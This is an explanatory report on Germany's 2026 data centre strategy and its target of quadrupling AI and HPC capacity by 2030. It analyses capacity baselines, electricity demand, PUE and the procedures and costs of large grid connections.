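# Germany's 2030 target to quadruple AI computing capacity: electricity prices, grid connections and efficiency rules

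## What has Germany promised, and what do the figures measure?

A data centre houses servers, storage and network equipment, along with the cooling and power supply they need. The training and use of artificial intelligence (AI) has raised demand for much larger ones. On 18 March 2026 the German federal government adopted the country's first national data centre strategy. Compared with 2025, it wants to at least double data centre capacity in Germany by 2030, and to at least quadruple the part that serves AI and high-performance computing (HPC), the large calculations that research institutes and engineers run on supercomputers.

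The reasons for the target are economic and political. The German government's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026) describes Germany as Europe's largest data centre market, but one with hardly any commercial AI capacity and a heavy dependence on cloud companies from outside Europe. Those companies are subject to foreign laws that apply beyond their home countries' borders. Europe's share of worldwide data centre expansion is also shrinking relative to the United States and China.

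### The target and its 28 measures

In the document's introduction, the government promises more "data centre capacity" and "computing capacity". It names a unit only in the chapter on goals, where it uses the IT connection load, the maximum electrical power that a data centre's computing equipment is designed to draw. Germany has therefore promised to multiply electrical power for computers. A month later in parliament, the digital minister promised four times the computing power (Rechenleistung) for AI (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger, zur Rechenzentrumsstrategie*). That is a different quantity, and the government has named no indicator for it.

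The deadline is also unclear. Wildberger gave three and a half years from April 2026, or until autumn 2029. *Data centers*, an article on the news site heise online written on the day of the cabinet decision, gave four and a half years, or until autumn 2030. The one-year difference matters because German capacity grew by about 250 megawatts in 2025 alone.

The strategy contains 28 measures in three fields. Ten concern energy and sustainability, including all those on grid connections, electricity prices and efficiency rules. Six deal with sites, including a scheme for preferred areas and a check of permit procedures. The other twelve, on technology and sovereignty, range from support for a large European AI computing site to the use of cloud services in public administration.

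Most of the measures commit the government to a next step but not to a result. It will propose a new way of allocating grid connections, start a dialogue between data centre operators and the energy industry, lobby the European Commission, and examine a change to the local trade tax. It plans to start all the measures within twelve months, but those that cost extra federal money depend on future budgets. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *German Government Adopts National Data Center Strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as a non-binding policy framework whose effect depends on later laws and administrative decisions. That is a fair reading, since no company has to build anything and no authority faces a penalty if the capacity falls short. Some of the follow-up had begun by the end of July 2026, when an amendment to the Energy Efficiency Act, which sets efficiency duties for data centres, was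 before parliament.

The state also pays for little of the construction, so its influence lies almost entirely in the conditions under which others invest. On 31 July 2026, in reply to questions from the opposition party Die Linke, the government said it had no programme specifically for building or extending private data centres (Bundesregierung, *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität*, 2026). It would buy computing time from a planned AI "gigafactory" if a German consortium won the European competition for one, and it had at most 5 million euros available in 2026 for a European project on distributed computing. Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) puts total investment in German data centres that year at 23.5 billion euros.

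### Who has to act

The Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, under Karsten Wildberger, published the strategy and tracks the measures. Katherina Reiche's economics ministry, which is also responsible for energy, presented it with Wildberger, and the research and environment ministries helped write it. The finance ministry leads on the trade tax. The government wants municipalities that host data centres to receive a larger share of this tax, because the share is currently based on wages paid and data centres employ few people.

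The digital ministry is responsible for the target but does not control the most important conditions for meeting it. Outside the ministries, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, decides how to structure network charges, the fees that electricity users pay for the grids. The government could therefore write only that data centres "should" receive consideration in those charges. State authorities and municipalities apply most of the planning and building law, and grid operators handle connection requests. The European Commission must consent before data centres can be added to the list of industries that receive compensation for carbon costs in their electricity price.

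### Power, energy and connections

The target is in megawatts (MW), but climate and electricity statistics are mostly in terawatt-hours (TWh), and one does not convert directly into the other. A megawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy used by drawing one megawatt for one hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A terawatt-hour, the usual unit for a whole industry's yearly consumption, is a million megawatt-hours.

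The German figures for 2025 show why. *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), a study by the Borderstep Institute for the digital industry association Bitkom, put the IT connection load at 2,980 MW and the electricity consumption at 21.3 TWh, about 4 percent of gross national consumption. Computers with a load of 2,980 MW would use 26 TWh if they ran at full power all year, before any cooling. Cooling and other overhead are included in the 21.3 TWh, and without them just under 15 TWh remain for the computers. That is an average draw of about 1,700 MW, a little under 60 percent of what the equipment was designed for. Commentators easily confuse the units and the two goals. In its report on the strategy, heise online raised the prospect of 84 TWh by 2030, four times the consumption of all data centres, although the government wants to quadruple only AI and HPC capacity.

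A data centre draws power for cooling, power conversion and lighting as well as for its computers. Its grid connection capacity is the maximum it may draw from the grid in total. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of the overhead, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The German average was 1.43 in 2025, down from about 1.8 in 2010. At 1.43, a data centre whose computers draw 100 MW takes 143 MW from the grid. PUE is normally a yearly average, so the peak on a hot day can be higher. German reports often use the word Anschlussleistung for both grid connection capacity and the power drawn by the computing equipment, so anyone adding a planned site to the national count needs to check which one its figure measures.

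In its questions, Die Linke raised a well-known weakness of PUE. The metric measures how efficiently the building runs, but not how efficiently the computers use their power. If an operator replaces efficient servers with wasteful ones and the cooling load grows more slowly than the computing load, PUE improves even though consumption rises.

Just over half of German capacity is in colocation data centres, where the operator rents out space, power and cooling and the customers run their own machines. The large international cloud companies own giant sites in many other countries, but have so far rented almost everything they use in Germany. A colocation operator must provide the power promised in its contracts, but has little influence over how much of it customers draw. When a hall is half used, the computing load is small but some of the overhead stays the same, which worsens the PUE.

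Germany's electricity grid has two levels with different owners. The transmission grid carries electricity over long distances at extra-high voltage, 220,000 or 380,000 volts. Four transmission system operators (TSOs) run it, each in its own part of the country: 50Hertz, Amprion, TenneT Germany and TransnetBW. Regional and municipal distribution system operators (DSOs) run the distribution grids, which operate at high, medium and low voltage. Large data centres often connect at the high-voltage level, usually 110,000 volts, and so deal with a DSO. Some of the largest projects connect at the substations where that level meets the transmission grid.

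### The starting point in 2025

Germany has about 2,000 data centres with more than 100 kW of IT connection load. About 100 of them exceed 5 MW, and these supply half of the national capacity, according to Bitkom. More than 1,100 MW, over a third of the total, is in and around Frankfurt, where data centres clustered near the city's banks and DE-CIX, one of the world's largest internet exchange points. Land and grid capacity there are now running short. Relative to the size of its economy, Germany's capacity ranks around the middle among European countries, behind Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden.

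Borderstep attributes 27 percent of the 2,980 MW, about 800 MW, to IT installations of under 100 kilowatts. These are the server rooms of firms and offices, which are not data centres in the ordinary sense. In its strategy, the government uses the total as the IT connection load of "data centres" without mentioning that it includes them. Anyone who later checks the target will have to include the server rooms too, or the figures won't be comparable.

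The figure is also an estimate. Borderstep calculates it from data on server sales and a model of Germany's data centres, which describes the typical equipment in each size class, including the air conditioning and the age of the servers. The institute also keeps a database of 600 actual sites, which covers almost all colocation, cloud and research data centres. Those account for about 60 percent of capacity. The rest belongs mainly to companies and authorities that publish almost nothing about their computer rooms, and Borderstep distributes it among the federal states according to their economic output. The government considers this the most comprehensive calculation available and therefore the most reliable. It is probably right, but the national total is more reliable than the regional figures.

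When Borderstep wrote its study in autumn 2025, Germany had no large commercial data centre that served only AI. The country's largest known commercial AI installation belonged to Aleph Alpha and had 512 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation. The JUPITER supercomputer at the public research centre in Jülich was to have about 24,000. Elon Musk's company xAI was reportedly using 200,000. Commercial projects have followed, including an industrial AI site in Munich that Wildberger mentioned in April 2026.

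### How much of the capacity was AI?

The fourfold goal depends on the AI and HPC share in 2025, which is the weakest number in the strategy. The government puts it at just under 500 MW and cites Borderstep's share of 15 percent. But 15 percent of 2,980 MW is 447 MW, while the slides that Bitkom (2025) published on the same study show 530 MW. Deloitte's estimate is 1.6 GW, which the government mentions only in a footnote.

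| Estimate for 2025 | AI and HPC capacity | Share of 2,980 MW | Four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent share, Bitkom | 447 MW | 15% | 1,788 MW |
| Rounded figure, Bundesregierung | about 500 MW | 17% | about 2,000 MW |
| Slides, Bitkom | 530 MW | 18% | 2,120 MW |
| AI-capable sites, Deloitte | 1,600 MW | 54% | 6,400 MW |

Borderstep's and Deloitte's figures differ mostly because they use different definitions. Borderstep counts powerful computer systems that do AI or HPC work, while Deloitte counts the connection load of data centres that could in principle house such systems, whatever they house today. It is uncertain how many could, because Borderstep found that German data centres outside research were still almost all air-cooled and therefore of limited use for the most powerful computers, although operators can now fit liquid-cooled servers into air-cooled halls. The status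 of the 1.6 GW is also unclear in the strategy, which describes it as existing capacity and, a page later, as current demand for AI computing. The government notes there that such forecasts come without detailed information on assumptions and models.

Deloitte's figure of 1.6 GW is too high to be the target's baseline, because quadrupling it would give 6.4 GW, more than Germany's total capacity would reach after doubling. Borderstep's figure fits the target but may be too low. The institute assumes that the international cloud companies are installing AI systems in their German data centres, but it has no data on how many.

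The distinction could still make it difficult to check whether Germany has met its target. The government describes the 2025 share as capacity "used" for HPC and AI, but in the same chapter describes the expected 2030 share as capacity that "can be used" for them. It sets no rule for when a site counts as an AI data centre. Germany already had about four fifths of the roughly 2 GW it is aiming for before any new construction if usable capacity counts, but only a quarter if the capacity must be in use for HPC and AI. The newest Borderstep figures, which BÖRSE ONLINE reported in November 2026, put AI and HPC use at 670 MW for that year.

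### What a count in megawatts leaves out

Standard servers became 26 percent more energy-efficient each year between 2017 and 2022, according to research cited by Borderstep, so a megawatt of them could do a little more than three times as much work after five years. If that pace held until 2030, a doubled IT connection load filled with new servers could do more than six times as much work as in 2025. An operator who replaces old machines with new ones within the same power limit also adds a good deal of computing, but nothing to the national count. The government's target and Wildberger's "computing power" can therefore differ widely. The calculation is only an illustration, since AI chips improve at their own rate and operators do not replace everything at once.

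The count also does not reflect ownership. A hall that a German provider fills with its own machines counts the same as one that an American cloud company rents in Frankfurt, although the strategy's main political argument is independence from such companies. A half-empty building counts at its full design load.

Die Linke asked whether the government had any other indicator of actual computing capacity. The government named none and said it had deliberately chosen IT connection load, which had become the international standard for measuring computing capacity and currently offered the best comparability. This argument has some merit, because counting computing operations would require data on which chips are in which data centres, and not even Borderstep has those data for the largest cloud companies. Megawatts are the right unit for judging whether the grid can support the expansion, because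 power at the connection point is scarce, but they are a poor measure of how much AI the country can run. When asked about the hardware's own power consumption, the government said it planned no measures aimed solely at reducing it, since operators had their own interest in saving energy.

A more serious problem for the target is that the government knows little about its own progress. It has no comprehensive list of data centres under construction or in planning, partly, it says, because most are private investments. It holds confidential company information on some projects but will not publish it. An updated strategy, with a report on the state of each measure, is due every twelve months from March 2027. The government wants to check the capacity figures themselves for the first time at the end of the legislative term, normally early 2029, to give the measures time to take effect. On Wildberger's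 reading of the deadline, that leaves only a few months to correct a shortfall, far less time than it takes to build a large data centre.

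## How much new capacity and electricity does the target require?

Germany had an IT connection load of 2,980 MW in 2025, so doubling it means reaching 5,960 MW by the end of 2030. Operators would have to add an average of 596 MW a year, or grow capacity at a constant 14.9 percent a year. In 2025 they added about 250 MW, or 9 percent. That was well above the average for 2020 to 2025, which was about 150 MW a year according to Bitkom's figures.

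The additions are unlikely to be equal each year. At a constant growth rate of 14.9 percent a year, Germany would add about 440 MW in 2026 and 770 MW in 2030, with almost half of the total increase coming in the last two years. Some delay is normal because large projects take years, and it makes a shortfall hard to see until late. If the deadline is autumn 2029, as the digital minister's speech implied, the average addition rises to nearly 800 MW a year and the growth rate to about 20 percent.

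Quadrupling Germany's 2025 AI and HPC capacity by 2030 would bring it to 2,000 MW on the government's rounded baseline, or 2,120 MW on Bitkom's figure of 530 MW. Both require growth of 32 percent a year, compared with 12 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, when capacity rose from 300 to 530 MW. AI and HPC alone would have to add at least 300 MW a year on average, more than the entire German market added in 2025.

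The national total also includes about 800 MW in small server rooms, a segment that Bitkom says is growing only slightly. If it stays at 800 MW, capacity in full data centres must grow from about 2,180 to 5,160 MW, a factor of almost 2.4, or 19 percent a year. The target is a net figure, so any capacity lost when old sites close before 2030 must also be replaced.

### How ambitious is the target?

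The Borderstep Institute calculated both the 2025 baseline and a forecast for 2030 in a study for Bitkom, published four months before the government adopted its strategy. The table compares the two. The row for other capacity is the total minus AI and HPC.

| IT connection load in MW | 2025 | Borderstep forecast for 2030 | Target for 2030 | Target minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and HPC | 530 | 2,020 | 2,120 | 100 |
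| Other capacity | 2,450 | 3,020 | 3,840 | 820 |
| Total | 2,980 | 5,040 | 5,960 | 920 |

The fourfold increase in AI capacity, the part of the strategy that received the most attention, is almost exactly what Borderstep already expected. It is slightly below the forecast if measured from the government's baseline of 500 MW. The overall target is more demanding. It exceeds the forecast by 920 MW, nearly all of it in ordinary computing. Borderstep expects ordinary computing capacity to grow by 23 percent in five years, but it would have to grow by 57 percent to meet both targets exactly.

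Extra AI capacity could also close the gap, since the government wants "at least" a quadrupling. If ordinary capacity follows the forecast, Germany can still double its total by building about 2,940 MW for AI and HPC, five and a half times the 2025 level. The strategy does not specify which of these two routes to take, although they need quite different sites and cooling.

The AI target matches Borderstep's forecast, which already assumes a sharp acceleration in growth. Borderstep allowed for the failure of some announced projects, but warned that scarce grid connections, regulatory uncertainty and slow permits could hold growth back. It was also unsure how quickly customers would fill the new space. To meet the AI target, the government mainly needs to remove obstacles to investments that companies already want to make. For the remaining 900 MW or so, it would need to attract projects that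 Borderstep did not expect by 2030.

Much of the expected growth also depends on a few foreign customers. Borderstep expects colocation data centres to account for nearly all the growth and to provide over 60 percent of capacity in 2030, up from just over half. Their most important customers are the large international cloud companies. Borderstep thinks the political and economic situation makes it hard to predict how much these companies will invest in Germany, and that they might begin to run their own sites there as they do elsewhere. Another 770 MW of the forecast increase comes from edge data centres, which are smaller sites close to the users or machines they serve. Their capacity would have to quadruple from 240 MW.

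Bitkom counted almost 5,500 MW of announced projects in autumn 2025, nearly twice what the overall target requires. It was unclear how many would be built, and some would open only after 2030.

Doubling capacity would do little more than let Germany keep pace internationally. Bitkom's slides show American capacity roughly doubling, from 48 GW in 2024 to a forecast 95 GW in 2030. Capacity in Europe as a whole was expected to grow by about 70 percent, as was Germany's before the strategy. If Germany meets its target, its capacity will grow faster than that of its European neighbours but will still be only about a sixteenth of America's.

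### What changed in the November 2026 forecast

Borderstep's forecast for 2030 rose from 4,850 MW in Bitkom (2024) to 5,040 MW a year later. On 3 November 2026, Bitkom presented a new study with a first estimate for 2026 and an outlook to 2035.

BÖRSE ONLINE reported that AI and HPC used 670 MW in 2026, about 20 percent of all capacity. That is up 140 MW, or 26 percent, from 530 MW in 2025. Growth has picked up a lot but is still short of the required 32 percent. Germany needs another 1,330 to 1,450 MW in four years, or 330 to 360 MW a year. If 670 MW is a fifth of the total, the total is about 3,350 MW. This implies growth of roughly 370 MW in 2026, more than the 250 MW of 2025 but well below 596 MW. However, the 20 percent is rounded, and a difference of one percentage point would change the total by more than 150 MW.

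The new forecast for 2030 is 35 to 38 TWh of electricity. The equivalent capacity in megawatts depends on how heavily operators use their equipment and how much electricity they need for cooling. If the computers draw 57 percent of their design load on average, as in 2025, and the PUE is between 1.3 and 1.42, the forecast corresponds to an IT connection load of about 4,900 to 5,900 MW. The middle of this range is above the old forecast of 5,040 MW, but even the top is slightly below the target.

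Germany could meet Bitkom's expectations for 2035 and still miss its 2030 targets. Bitkom expects AI and HPC capacity of about 5,300 MW by 2035, or 55 percent of all capacity, which implies a total of roughly 9,600 MW. If capacity grows by a constant percentage each year from 2026 to 2035, Germany would have about 1,700 MW for AI and HPC and 5,400 MW overall in 2030, and would miss both targets. If it adds the same number of megawatts each year, it would have about 2,700 MW and 6,100 MW, and would meet both. Neither path is a forecast. The next two or three years matter a good deal because a late start would leave time to reach the 2035 figure but not the 2030 one.

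### Does Germany need more than the target?

Some estimates of demand are far higher. According to the 2025 Bitkom study, the consultancy Deloitte expects Germany's need for AI data centre capacity to triple from 1.6 GW in 2025 to 4.8 GW in 2030, and McKinsey has forecast similar growth rates for Europe. Germany's increase of 3.2 GW would exceed what the government wants to add for all data centre uses combined.

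The two sets of figures are hard to compare because Deloitte counts capacity that could house AI systems, which makes its baseline three times as high as Borderstep's. Deloitte's growth rate of about 25 percent a year is lower than the 32 percent the government is aiming for. Deloitte's tripling would give only about 1,600 MW if applied to Borderstep's baseline of 530 MW. The gap between Deloitte's 4.8 GW and the target of roughly 2 GW therefore mostly reflects different definitions, and is not good evidence that Germany is planning for less than half of what it needs.

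The Berlin think tank KIRA has estimated Germany's need for AI computing capacity at between 0.8 and 5.9 GW by 2028. The low end is little more than the 670 MW already in use in 2026, while the high end is about the total computing capacity, including ordinary computing, that the government wants by 2030. This range is too wide to show whether the target is too low.

Borderstep forecasts what operators will probably build under German conditions, including a shortage of grid connections, while Deloitte estimates how much capacity users would want. Deloitte's figure can exceed Borderstep's for years if users rent computing abroad. Kilian Wagner, who is responsible for sustainable digital infrastructure at Bitkom, argues that Germany can choose only where the data centres for its users are built, since companies and households will use digital services in any case. Wagner speaks for an industry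 that wants cheaper electricity and faster permits, but his argument is sound for most cloud services. It also implies that a shortfall in Germany would not stop German firms from using AI. It would make Germany more dependent on other countries, which the government wants to avoid by setting a target.

### From megawatts to terawatt-hours

The electricity the target requires each year is the IT connection load multiplied by the hours in a year, the average utilisation and the PUE. Utilisation here means the average power the computers draw as a share of their design load.

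Utilisation averaged 57 percent in 2025, with the computers drawing about 1,700 MW of a 2,980 MW design load. Customers drew much less power than they had booked, because servers idle at night, firms keep spare machines for failures and new tenants move in gradually. Empty halls explain little of the unused capacity, since estimates of the 2025 vacancy rate in the Frankfurt area ranged from under 1 to 3 percent.

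In 2030, 5,960 MW running at full power all year would use 52 TWh before cooling. The table applies different utilisation rates and PUE values to that figure.

| Average utilisation | PUE 1.43 | PUE 1.3 | PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 percent | 43 TWh | 39 TWh | 36 TWh |
| 65 percent | 49 TWh | 44 TWh | 41 TWh |
| 70 percent | 52 TWh | 48 TWh | 44 TWh |

A PUE of 1.3 is a reasonable assumption for the national average in 2030. The average fell from 1.63 in 2020 to 1.42 in 2026, and at the same pace it would be about 1.28 in 2030. However, the latest drop was only from 1.43 to 1.42. If the existing half of the capacity stays at 1.43, the new half has to reach about 1.17 for the average to be 1.3.

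Utilisation is the more uncertain number, and AI is likely to raise it. Most of the money in a data centre goes into hardware. In 2025, operators and users in Germany spent about 12 billion euros on IT hardware and 3.3 billion on buildings and their technical equipment. AI chips are especially expensive and lose value quickly as better ones appear, so owners have a strong reason to keep them busy. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips day and night for weeks, whereas an office server is little used on Sundays. The company training the model also often controls the whole installation, so it can plan its load in a way that a colocation operator with many tenants cannot.

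Several factors could keep AI systems below full load. Demand on chips that answer users' questions varies over the day, although operators can fill quiet hours with other work. Training runs stop for faults and to save intermediate results. New AI halls will also be partly empty for some time after they open, and many halls will be new in 2030 because most of the target's growth comes at the end. If AI and HPC systems ran at 80 percent and everything else stayed at 57 percent, the average would be 65 percent and consumption about 44 TWh. That is a plausible central estimate if Germany meets both targets, with 39 TWh as a cautious estimate and 48 TWh as a high one.

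More efficient servers would not reduce these figures much, because a target set in megawatts fixes the electrical load, regardless of how much computing it supports.

When Die Linke asked how much additional electricity new data centres would need, the federal government cited 31 TWh for 2030. This figure comes from an expert report for the economics ministry, which was published in January 2025, more than a year before the strategy, and does not include the government's plan. At 57 percent utilisation and a PUE of 1.3, it corresponds to about 4,800 MW, close to Bitkom's 2024 forecast and more than 1,100 MW below the target. Consumption would rise by just under 10 TWh from 2025 in the expert report, but by 17 to 26 TWh if Germany meets its target. Bitkom's later forecast, from November, is also higher than the report's, at 35 to 38 TWh.

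Bitkom estimates that German data centres will use 23 TWh of electricity in 2026, about as much as 6.5 million households. To reach 39 TWh in 2030, their consumption would have to grow by almost 4 TWh a year after 2026, compared with less than 2 TWh in 2026.

### Does Germany generate enough electricity?

Germany could probably supply the additional electricity over a whole year. Data centres used about 4 percent of gross national consumption in 2025, which implies a national total of around 530 TWh. An additional 17 to 26 TWh is 3 to 5 percent of that total and would raise data centres' share to 7 to 9 percent of today's consumption.

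The government told parliament in July 2026 that electricity consumption in Germany had fallen in recent years despite the growth of data centres, and that their demand should therefore not be viewed in isolation. This is a fair point about annual energy. Germany used more electricity a few years ago, so it can presumably supply a few percent more again, particularly as it keeps expanding renewable power, which has covered more than half of its consumption since 2023. But the past decline does not guarantee that enough electricity will be available for data centres in 2030. The government also wants more heat pumps, electric cars and electrified factories, which will compete for the same additional electricity, and demand will rise further if industrial production recovers.

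The annual balance also doesn't show whether supply meets demand in individual hours. Data centres draw almost as much power on a January evening as at noon in June. Their additional consumption is equivalent to 2 to 3 GW around the clock, compared with an average national load of about 60 GW. In a calm, dark winter week, wind and solar plants meet only a small part of demand, and the rest has to come from coal and gas plants, storage and imports. Germany is closing its coal plants, and the government wants new gas-fired power stations for such weeks. The new data centres would need the output of several large gas-fired units then, and units that are not under construction soon will be of little help by 2030. Data centres would worsen an existing problem, though they would be far from its main cause.

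The European Union's emissions trading system limits the climate damage from data centres' electricity use, but it does not guarantee that Germany meets its national targets. The government argues that it does ensure Germany reaches those targets precisely, because it covers the electricity data centres buy. The system caps the total emissions of the power stations and factories it covers. If German gas plants run more for data centres, the price of allowances rises and someone else in the system has to emit less. But the cap is European, so those reductions may take place in Poland or Spain.

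Location is a more immediate difficulty than annual or hourly electricity supply, because surplus wind power on the coast does not help a data centre in Frankfurt if the lines between them are full. Hesse, which includes the Frankfurt cluster, had 1,131 MW of IT connection load in 2025, and companies had announced another 1,805 MW there, about a third of the national total. Bitkom rates the northern states of Schleswig-Holstein, Lower Saxony and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern highest for grid capacity and green electricity. Companies had announced only 83 MW in Schleswig-Holstein and Lower Saxony combined, and 1,000 MW in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, all of it in one uncertain project.

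Average utilisation of 57 percent lowers the electricity bill and the need for fuel, but a grid operator that has promised a customer 100 MW must still be able to deliver it at any time. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, the additional 2,980 MW of computing equipment would need roughly 3,600 to 3,900 MW of grid connection capacity, and somewhat more if data centre operators plan for cooling on the hottest days. On average, data centres would draw only 2,000 to 3,000 MW more than in 2025, so part of the capacity reserved for them would be unused for much of the year.

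### Demand after 2030

Grid companies plan further ahead than the strategy does and work with much higher figures. The second draft of the grid development plan, in which the TSOs set out which lines Germany will need, assumes that data centres will use 78 to 116 TWh in 2037 and 2045. The Bundesnetzagentur was consulting on the draft in July 2026. Bitkom expects 56 to 70 TWh for 2035, and the economics ministry's expert report gives 80 TWh for 2045. The highest figure, 116 TWh, would be more than a fifth of Germany's present electricity consumption.

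Different methods explain much of the spread. The expert report forecasts how the market will develop, while the grid plan relies on a survey in which large consumers report the connection capacity they want. A developer loses little by reporting a project that may never open, but loses a lot if the grid has no room for one that does, so such a survey will tend to overstate demand. The grid plan's figures are therefore a weak basis for predicting consumption in 2045. They are easier to defend as a basis for building lines, because a line that is too small delays every customer behind it for years, whereas other users can take up spare capacity.

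The government says its current planning, including the draft grid development plan and the draft scenarios for the next one, already accounts for the growing demand. Two documents covering the whole power system, the new long-term scenarios and the 2027 system development strategy, were still in preparation in July 2026. The government will have to decide whether to base them on the 31 TWh it cited to parliament or on the 39 to 48 TWh that its target implies.

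## How does a large data centre get a grid connection, and why does it take years?

The target requires 3,600 to 3,900 MW of new grid connection capacity, equivalent to 36 to 39 data centres with 100 MW connections. If cooling and other overhead add a quarter to the computing load at peak, each connection can supply 80 MW of computing equipment. The developer also needs a building permit, tenants and a great deal of money, but the grid connection usually takes longest.

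### From first enquiry to switch-on

The developer first chooses a voltage level. At 20,000 volts, a common medium voltage, a 100 MW site draws almost 2,900 amperes, and the grid operator would have to lay many cables side by side. At 110,000 volts the current falls to about 525 amperes, which a single circuit can carry. *Netzanschluss für KI*, a briefing by the German electrical engineering association VDE, gives 110,000 volts as the usual level for AI sites above 100 MW, with two or three separate feeds so that the site keeps running if one fails. The developer therefore normally applies to a distribution system operator (DSO), which runs the 110,000-volt grid, or to the transmission system operator (TSO) if the project is much larger or the regional grid has no spare capacity.

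Most projects begin with an informal enquiry. The developer asks whether the grid near a plot has room, often while comparing several plots and operators. A formal application requires much more. *Eckpunkte für ein zukunftsfähiges Netzanschluss-Verfahren am HöS-Netz* (2025), a proposal from the four TSOs (ÜNB in German) to the economics ministry, lists the minimum documents for an application to their own grid. They include the landowner's authorisation, a plan for the cable route and the permits, a circuit diagram, a credit report and a curve showing how the site's power needs will grow over the years.

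The operator's engineers then carry out a grid study, in which they model the grid with the new load and check whether every line and transformer stays within its limits, even when one of them fails. They also check the voltage. AI systems can change their power draw quickly when a calculation starts or stops, so VDE wants the connection point to have a high short-circuit capacity, which keeps the voltage steady during such jumps.

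If the study finds room, the operator offers a connection with a specified location, size and date. The ÜNB planned about ten months from the application phase to the offer, with one study covering all the applications in a round. Each applicant pays a flat fee of 50,000 euros. Those who receive an offer have one month to accept it by making a first payment. The operator reserves capacity for those who accept, and if someone declines, other applicants can move up.

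After that, the grid operator and the developer design the connection and negotiate the contracts. The grid operator extends its substation and builds the line, though the developer may take on part of this work. The developer builds a substation on its own land to step the voltage down for the data halls. Finally, engineers test the protection systems, switch on the connection and raise the load in stages.

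| Step for a 100 MW project | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Site comparison and informal enquiry | 1 to 3 months |
| Application, grid study and offer | about 10 months |
| Acceptance and first payment | 1 month |
| Design and contracts | about 1 year |
| Permits, equipment and construction, with room at an existing substation | 2 to 4 years |
| The same, with a new substation or line | 5 to 10 years |
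| Tests and energising | 1 to 3 months |

The ten months and the one month come from the TSOs' plan. DSOs have their own procedures, which can be faster or slower. The other durations are rough estimates, and some of the steps can overlap. The durations add up to 4 to 6.5 years if an existing substation has room, and 7 to 12.5 years if it does not.

### What does the developer pay?

The developer pays for the equipment that serves only its own site, such as the line to the substation. It also pays a construction cost contribution (Baukostenzuschuss), a one-off fee towards the wider grid. According to Energy-Storage.news' *German high court maintains BKZ construction fee for BESS*, anyone who can draw substantial power from the grid owes this fee before or during construction, while pure power plants do not. The Federal Court of Justice has confirmed that the fee also applies to batteries.

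No law fixes the contribution that large users pay for a grid connection. Above low voltage, operators only have to follow the general rules of non-discriminatory grid operation, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's position paper on the contribution. Since 2009 they have generally used the capacity price model. The capacity price is the annual network charge that large users pay for each kilowatt of their highest draw, and the contribution is this price multiplied by the connection capacity they order. The price varies by operator, voltage level and year, so Germany has no single national rate. At 100 euros per kilowatt, a plausible order of magnitude, a developer would pay 10 million euros for a 100 MW connection.

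The contribution is small compared with the cost of the data centre. Dividing the 3.3 billion euros spent on buildings and technical equipment in 2025 by the roughly 250 MW added that year gives around 13 million euros per megawatt, or about 1 billion euros for a site with 80 MW of computing equipment, excluding servers. That figure is probably too high, since some of the money went into existing sites, but the contribution would still be only a percent or two of the building cost. It is unlikely to deter a serious developer and does little to discourage one from ordering more capacity than it needs.

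The TSOs proposed to collect the contribution in four instalments. The first, due when the developer accepts the offer, is 1,000 euros per megawatt, or 100,000 euros for this project. A developer can therefore reserve 100 MW of transmission grid capacity for an initial 150,000 euros, including the application fee.

### The duty to connect

Section 17 of the Energy Industry Act (Energiewirtschaftsgesetz) obliges grid operators to connect anyone who wants to draw electricity, on reasonable, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. An operator may refuse only if it can prove that the connection is impossible or unreasonable for operational, economic or technical reasons, according to the Act on gesetze.legal. It must give its reasons in writing. If it cites a lack of capacity, the applicant can demand details of what an expansion would involve.

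Under the Act, an operator that refuses a connection must still expand its grid to meet demand, as far as this is economically reasonable. In practice, a developer is therefore more likely to be offered a connection many years away than to be refused outright. The right to a connection is much weaker than it seems, because it does not include a right to one by a particular date. The federal government's grid package, a reform of the connection rules, would not change this because it sets no deadline, as Jendrischik (2026) points out in *Rheinisches Revier*.

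European law limits how far Germany could relax the duty to connect customers. The EU's electricity market directive gives customers a right of access to the grid, which an operator can refuse if it lacks the necessary capacity. Stiftung Umweltenergierecht (2026), a research foundation for energy law, concludes that this right includes the physical connection. On that reading, the German parliament could not close crowded areas to new customers without meeting the directive's conditions for a refusal.

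Equal treatment is also why operators long handled requests in order of arrival, known in Germany as the greyhound principle (Windhundprinzip). The Act does not rank users by their value to the country, so an operator that put a data centre ahead of a factory risked a discrimination complaint. Nobody could dispute the date on which a request arrived. The method worked well enough while requests were few. The TSOs modelled their procedure for large consumers on the federal regulation for connecting power plants, which dates from 2007, when its drafters expected about ten cases a year in all of Germany. By September 2025 the TSOs had 681 requests from battery projects alone.

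The law permitted operators to allocate capacity by application date but did not require it. In July 2025 the energy industry association BDEW had described five ways of allocating capacity that it considered compatible with the Act, including a ranking by project maturity and an auction. An operator may treat applicants differently if it has an objective reason and applies it to everyone. The application date was the easiest criterion to defend, but it rewarded those who applied early, however vague their plans were.

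The transmission system operators have ranked connection requests by maturity since April 2026. The grid package would change the rules for awarding connections more broadly, and the government's bill was before parliament in September (Bundestag, *Gesetz regelt Vergabe von Netzanschlüssen neu*, 2026). In early December the governing parties were still discussing parts of their energy legislation (Wiedemann, *Energiepaket*, 2026).

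### Why does the work take so long?

The substation is often the first obstacle. A transformer that links the extra-high-voltage grid to the 110,000-volt grid typically handles around 300 MW. Because the supply has to survive the failure of any single component, a substation with two such transformers can safely deliver little more than one could alone. A 100 MW data centre takes up about a third of that capacity.

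A substation with enough power may still have no free switch bay (Schaltfeld), the set of circuit breakers and measuring devices that connects a line to the substation. Each line needs its own bay, so a data centre that wants two or three feeds needs two or three bays. According to the TSOs, the main shortages in the transmission grid are free bays and their own project staff, while DSOs more often run short of power. A small request in the transmission grid can therefore take up as many bays as a large one. Operators can add bays if the site has space, and the TSOs are extending and building substations, but they still expected connection capacity to remain limited in the short and medium term (ÜNB, 2026).

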